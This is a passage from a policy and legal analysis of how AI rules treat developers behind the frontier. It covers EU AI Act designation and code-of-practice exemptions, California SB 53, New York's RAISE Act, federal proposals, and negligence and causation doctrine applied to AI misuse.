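| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | No | No |

Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4, but only Grok 4 is over either threshold. The Commission can still designate a model like Kimi K2.5 if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The criteria include benchmark results, autonomy and the number of users. The Commission presumes a large effect on the market once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

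A provider that crosses the threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission. With the notification, it can argue that its model should be an exception because the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. A developer behind the frontier might argue that it used a lot of computing power inefficiently and that its model is much less capable than the best ones. The provider has to support its argument with evidence, and the Commission can reject it.

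Under this definition, a model with the same abilities can drop out of the class as the frontier moves. By October 2026, the best models scored 169, far above GPT-4's 126. A company that trained a new model to GPT-4's level with the same computing power would still have to notify the Commission, but it could make a good case that the model no longer matched the most advanced ones. Unless society's defences had improved since 2023, the model would be no safer than GPT-4 was then, because it could do all the same things.

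It isn't settled how far behind a model must be to fall outside the definition. The definition refers to the most advanced models in the plural, so a model that trails the best one by a few months may still match the group. If the Commission instead compared each model only with the best one at the time, even a short lag might exclude it. That would defeat much of the law's purpose by exempting nearly everyone except the current leader.

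A model doesn't leave the class automatically when better ones appear. If the Commission has designated a model, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months but must give new and detailed reasons. The Act doesn't set out a similar procedure for models classified through the computing presumption. The Commission can also change the computing threshold to reflect the state of the art, but it's unclear whether that would mean raising it because leaders are using more computing power or lowering it because followers need less to reach a given capability.

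### What the EU's code of practice allows

Companies can use the code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. The code's chapter on safety and security has the clearest rule in any of these instruments that depends on how a model's capabilities compare with those of other models. A model is exempt from the security commitment if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download.

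Read literally, the exemption doesn't cover a closed model that only equals the best open-weight model. It applies as soon as a better open-weight model appears, whether or not that model was released responsibly. If the Artificial Analysis Progress Index were the measure, every closed model scoring below 337 would have become exempt on 4 November 2026, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

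The code doesn't specify how to compare capabilities, and a single index would be a poor measure. As with Google DeepMind's security clause, the exemption is safe only if the comparison covers every dangerous capability.

The code has no equally simple exemption for filters, refusal training or monitoring. A signatory must reduce each systemic risk to a level it can justify as acceptable, using criteria it set in advance and leaving a margin for error. Signatories could disagree about whether to consider a rival's model when judging that risk. The code can be more definite about security because a better free model removes most of the reason to steal a weaker one, whereas filters on the weaker model still protect people who wouldn't switch.

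The code does offer lighter treatment for "similarly safe or safer models". A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators for a given risk if it can compare its model with a "safe reference model" and show that:

- it can't foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause that kind of harm
- the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences
- it knows of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that would increase the risk

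The reference model must have been through the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code came out. The signatory must know enough about how the reference model works and have no reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable. A developer can easily know that much about its own earlier models, but rarely about a rival's closed model.

This is nearly the reverse of a competitor clause. A follower benefits because its model resembles one with acceptable risks, so it can't use a dangerous rival as a reference. GLM-5.3 could hardly serve as a safe reference for hacking, given how easily testers bypassed its safeguards. The full-assessment requirement should also stop signatories from building long chains of comparisons, as American medical-device makers have done, at least for models released after the code.

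### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. The developer of such a model must publish a report before releasing the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, the developer must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

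These tests don't depend on who came first. Amazon is about six months behind the frontier, but its revenue is well over the line, so it would face all the duties if it trained a model with enough computing power. Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025 and would have to grow almost fivefold to reach the line. If it kept doubling every year, it would reach $840 million in 2028, and the extra duties would begin in 2029 at the earliest.

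SB 53 also has a fixed baseline in its definition of catastrophic risk, which is the closest American law comes to rejecting the moving baseline. The definition excludes information that people can already find in a similar form somewhere other than a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose model that chatbots run on. A developer can therefore cite a textbook or a website to show that information was already available, but not a competitor's chatbot.

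Rivals can still affect what a company does under SB 53. Each large developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards in its framework, and the state then enforces that framework. A company could include a competitor clause and comply with the law by following that clause.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the condition that amendments remove the ban and bring the law close to California's, including its $500 million revenue test. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers.

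The New York legislature's June 2025 bill also tried to address distillation by covering any smaller model trained on a frontier model's outputs if the computing for the smaller model cost more than $5 million. Without such a clause, a developer could copy much of a leader's capability with far less than 10²⁶ calculations. SB 53 counts the computing a developer uses to modify an earlier model, but has no separate test for a new model trained on another company's outputs.

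Even without distillation, a fixed threshold gradually lets followers out. DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than GPT-4 after 21 months with about a sixth of the computing. If the computing needed for a given capability kept falling at that rate, a follower that was t months behind a leader would need

C × 6^(−t/21)

calculations, where C is what the leader used. A follower five months behind a leader that had used exactly 10²⁶ would need about 6.5 × 10²⁵, and so would fall below the threshold with an equally capable model. The rate comes from a single pair of models, but any steady fall has the same effect. A law that treats leaders and followers identically on paper can still favour followers.

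In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues recommended that policymakers be able to update the values of their thresholds and replace the metrics themselves. SB 53 partly follows this recommendation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

### Bills in Congress

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) described the draft as a variation on the leading federal bill, the Frontier Act, and said the draft was stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He doubted that it was better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. The Next Web reported that under the draft, the government could block a model only by persuading a court that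 the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws.

In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a federal law covering models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a well-funded newcomer with hardly any customers.

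Both tests use fixed thresholds, so a large developer behind the frontier would have the same obligations as the leader. But Kimi K2.5 used only 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, so the proposal would not have covered it, whatever the finances of its developer, Moonshot. Lowering the computing threshold to 10²⁴ would have covered it, and the revenue and spending tests would still have exempted small companies and universities.

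### What would limits on the frontier ask of followers?

The heads of the leading companies have recently gone further and proposed limits on the frontier itself. Amodei set out five principles for legislation on 30 November. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. No distance is given for "near". Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", and Parekh reports that he puts China no more than six to twelve months behind. A six-month cutoff would cover most American competitors but might leave out most Chinese ones.

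A follower inside the line would face the same risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators as the leader. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports Amodei's reason, which is that "the defection of one company" is enough to endanger the public even if most of the others operate safely. If he is right, there is little reason to exempt a close follower.

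The proposed speed limit is less clear about whether followers would have to wait. It would temporarily bar a company from using a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve later models. A follower would have to wait too if that means greater than the company's own previous model, but only the leader would if it means greater than any existing model. Anthropic's own voluntary 14-day wait applies only after the company trains a model that advances the frontier, so a follower that made the same promise would have to wait only once it took the lead.

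Parekh reports that Amodei wants the legal wait to last 60 to 90 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the frontier by 64 days at its release. If the wait applied only to the leading developer, that developer could therefore lose much of its lead, although it could still improve its models in other ways while waiting.

Amodei would deal with Chinese developers behind the frontier mainly by slowing them down. Stanton lists export controls on chips, blocks on remote access to data centres, better protection of model weights, and a crackdown on distillation. These measures could keep Chinese developers behind for longer and give defenders more time, but they don't require those developers to put any safeguards on the models they eventually build.

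On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". According to Downes (2026), it would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Because the limits are relative to people, a follower that reached a threshold six months after the leader would have to meet the same requirement. Downes thinks the proposal amounts to having no limits. Parekh notes that it names no government role and no means of enforcement, so a follower that didn't sign up would have no obligations under it.

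OpenAI has suggested measuring models by how well they predict text after the first stage of training. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this measure, called perplexity or loss, would let developers compare models and set shared safety standards. In a reply on 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) describes the proposal as each developer adopting common limits and promising not to cross one until it can understand and monitor its own AI well enough. Under this proposal, a developer behind the frontier couldn't rely on the leader's progress in monitoring.

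But Kaplan points out that loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve problems. This is a serious gap for followers. Z.ai built GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 on the same base model, so both would have had the same loss, and a limit based on loss would have applied equally to both, even though GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high on building exploits.

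Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that among open-weight reasoning models with equally good base models, general capability still rose about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (likely range 35 to 75 percent). Ivanov isn't sure that the result carries over to closed models. If it does, a cap on loss could at best halve the pace of progress. A follower that hadn't reached the cap could also keep improving its base model until it matched the leader's.

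### Would the harm have happened anyway?

Amodei also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him as saying that complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect a company from liability, and agrees. Neither point settles whether a company counts as causing a harm when another model could have done the same.

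In a negligence case, the victim must usually show that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. American judges often decide whether a defendant was careless by weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it could be expected to prevent. This is the same comparison as in the earlier example of the 1,000 would-be misusers, so a follower could argue that safeguards that prevent one crime aren't worth the cost of three.

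A developer behind the frontier would have less success arguing that nobody else uses better safeguards. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a tugboat company lost two barges in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. The company pointed out that few tugs carried them. Judge Learned Hand held in 1932 that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". The developer's position is even weaker if the leader already uses the safeguard, because that shows it is practical.

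A rival's model could help a follower most on causation. Courts normally apply the but-for test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Suppose a criminal uses Heron, the invented model from the first section, to shut down a hospital's network, and would otherwise have done exactly the same with GLM-5.3. The hospital can't pass the test, because the attack would have happened without Heron.

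The test also works badly when a court can only estimate what each criminal would have done. A victim in a civil case has to show that a claim is more likely than not to be true. In the earlier example, 1,000 misusers each have a 1 percent chance of success. We can assume that once the follower drops its safeguards, half of those who would have used the existing model use the follower's instead.

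| Share who would have used the existing model | Crimes committed with the follower's model | Crimes that would not have happened otherwise | Chance that a given victim's case is one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 60% | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| 70% | 6.5 | 3 | 46% |
| 90% | 5.5 | 1 | 18% |

If this were the only evidence, every victim in the 60 percent row would win, including three whose attackers would have succeeded anyway. Every victim in the 70 percent row would lose, although the follower added three crimes. A small change in a number that nobody can measure well would reduce the follower's liability from seven crimes to none. In a real case, evidence about the individual attacker, such as failed attempts to use other models, could change the result.

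Even if the follower lost, it might owe less in damages. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas* (1932), a boy fell from a bridge in New Hampshire, grabbed an exposed electric wire and died of the shock. The court held that if the fall would have killed or crippled him anyway, the electricity company owed damages only for the additional harm the shock caused. In the hospital's case, though, the alternative to Heron is the same criminal using another company's product. Judges may be less willing to reduce damages for that than for an accidental fall.

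### Two fires and asbestos

If courts always applied the but-for test, two careless people could each escape liability by arguing that the other would have caused the harm anyway. Judges faced this problem long ago in cases where two fires merged and burned down a property that either would have destroyed alone. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin held a railway responsible for the whole loss, although a second fire of unknown origin would have been enough to cause it. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, generalises the rule by treating each of several acts as a cause if each alone would have been enough to cause the harm at the same time.

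Asbestos cases extended this kind of reasoning to many defendants. Clarence Borel installed insulation in Texas for more than thirty years, using asbestos products from several manufacturers. Nobody could tell whose fibres had made him ill. In 1973, a federal appeals court let a jury hold the manufacturers liable because jurors could find that each one's product had been a substantial factor in his disease.

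Later courts disagreed about how much a victim must prove against each company:

- In *Lohrmann* (1986), a federal appeals court required regular exposure to the defendant's product, over an extended period, close to where the victim worked.
- In *Rutherford* (1997), California's Supreme Court asked only whether the product had probably been a substantial factor in raising the victim's risk of cancer.
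- In *Boomer* (2013), Virginia's Supreme Court required that the exposure probably be sufficient on its own to cause the disease.
- In *Bostic* (2014), the Supreme Court of Texas dropped the but-for test for such cases but wanted evidence that the defendant's product had more than doubled the victim's risk.

In *Fairchild* (2002), Britain's highest court also relaxed the test. An employer who had materially increased a worker's risk of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, could be liable even if nobody could show which of several employers had caused the disease.

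These cases would help a victim whose attacker had used both models. If either model alone would have been enough for the attack, the two developers would resemble the people who started the two fires. If the attacker needed both, each model would meet the ordinary but-for test for causation.

The asbestos cases help less when the attacker could have used a rival's model but didn't. Every company held liable in those cases had made or supplied material that the victim could have breathed in. The attacker never used GLM-5.3, so it didn't contribute to the hospital's harm.

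The hospital could reply that this is a reason to hold Heron's developer liable, because Heron was the only model that did any damage. That reply fits the ordinary sense of causation, but a judge who applied the but-for test strictly would reject it. The result may depend on how precisely the court describes the harm. An attack on another day, or one that disabled fewer systems, would arguably have been a different harm, which would make Heron a but-for cause of the harm the hospital actually suffered.

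### What courts have yet to decide

No reported decision appears to have settled whether a developer can defeat a claim by showing that another AI model was available. The best-known early case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concerned a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed claims that the app was a defective product, but the parties settled before trial. Even at trial, the companies would have struggled to argue that he would have formed the same attachment to a rival's chatbot.

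Victims who sue over misuse face a further obstacle, because a criminal directly caused the harm. Courts often hold that a defendant isn't liable for someone else's deliberate crime unless it should have foreseen that crime. A developer that has published tests showing how much its model helps attackers can hardly claim that it didn't foresee an attack. With open weights, someone else may also have removed the safeguards before the criminal used the model, and it's unclear how much responsibility the original developer would still bear.

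Victims would also have to prove which model the attacker used. The developer of a closed model has records that a court can order it to hand over. A downloaded model may leave no records, so the victim of an attack with an open-weight model could lose for lack of evidence even if the law would otherwise hold the developer liable. When victims couldn't identify which company made the drug that harmed them, and the companies' drugs were identical, some American courts divided the damages among the companies by market share. But AI models differ from one another much more than those drugs did, and nobody knows the market share of a model that people copy freely.

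Under California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, a company can't escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but it can still present evidence about causation.

A new EU product liability directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI. Victims have to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Judges may presume the causal link if it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive excludes free and open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially.

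Under the directive, a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so a follower doesn't have to match the leader in every respect. The directive also lets a producer avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. But this defence is harder for a follower to use than for the first company to reach a capability, because the leader and outside testers may have spent months publishing what can go wrong by the time the follower's model comes out.
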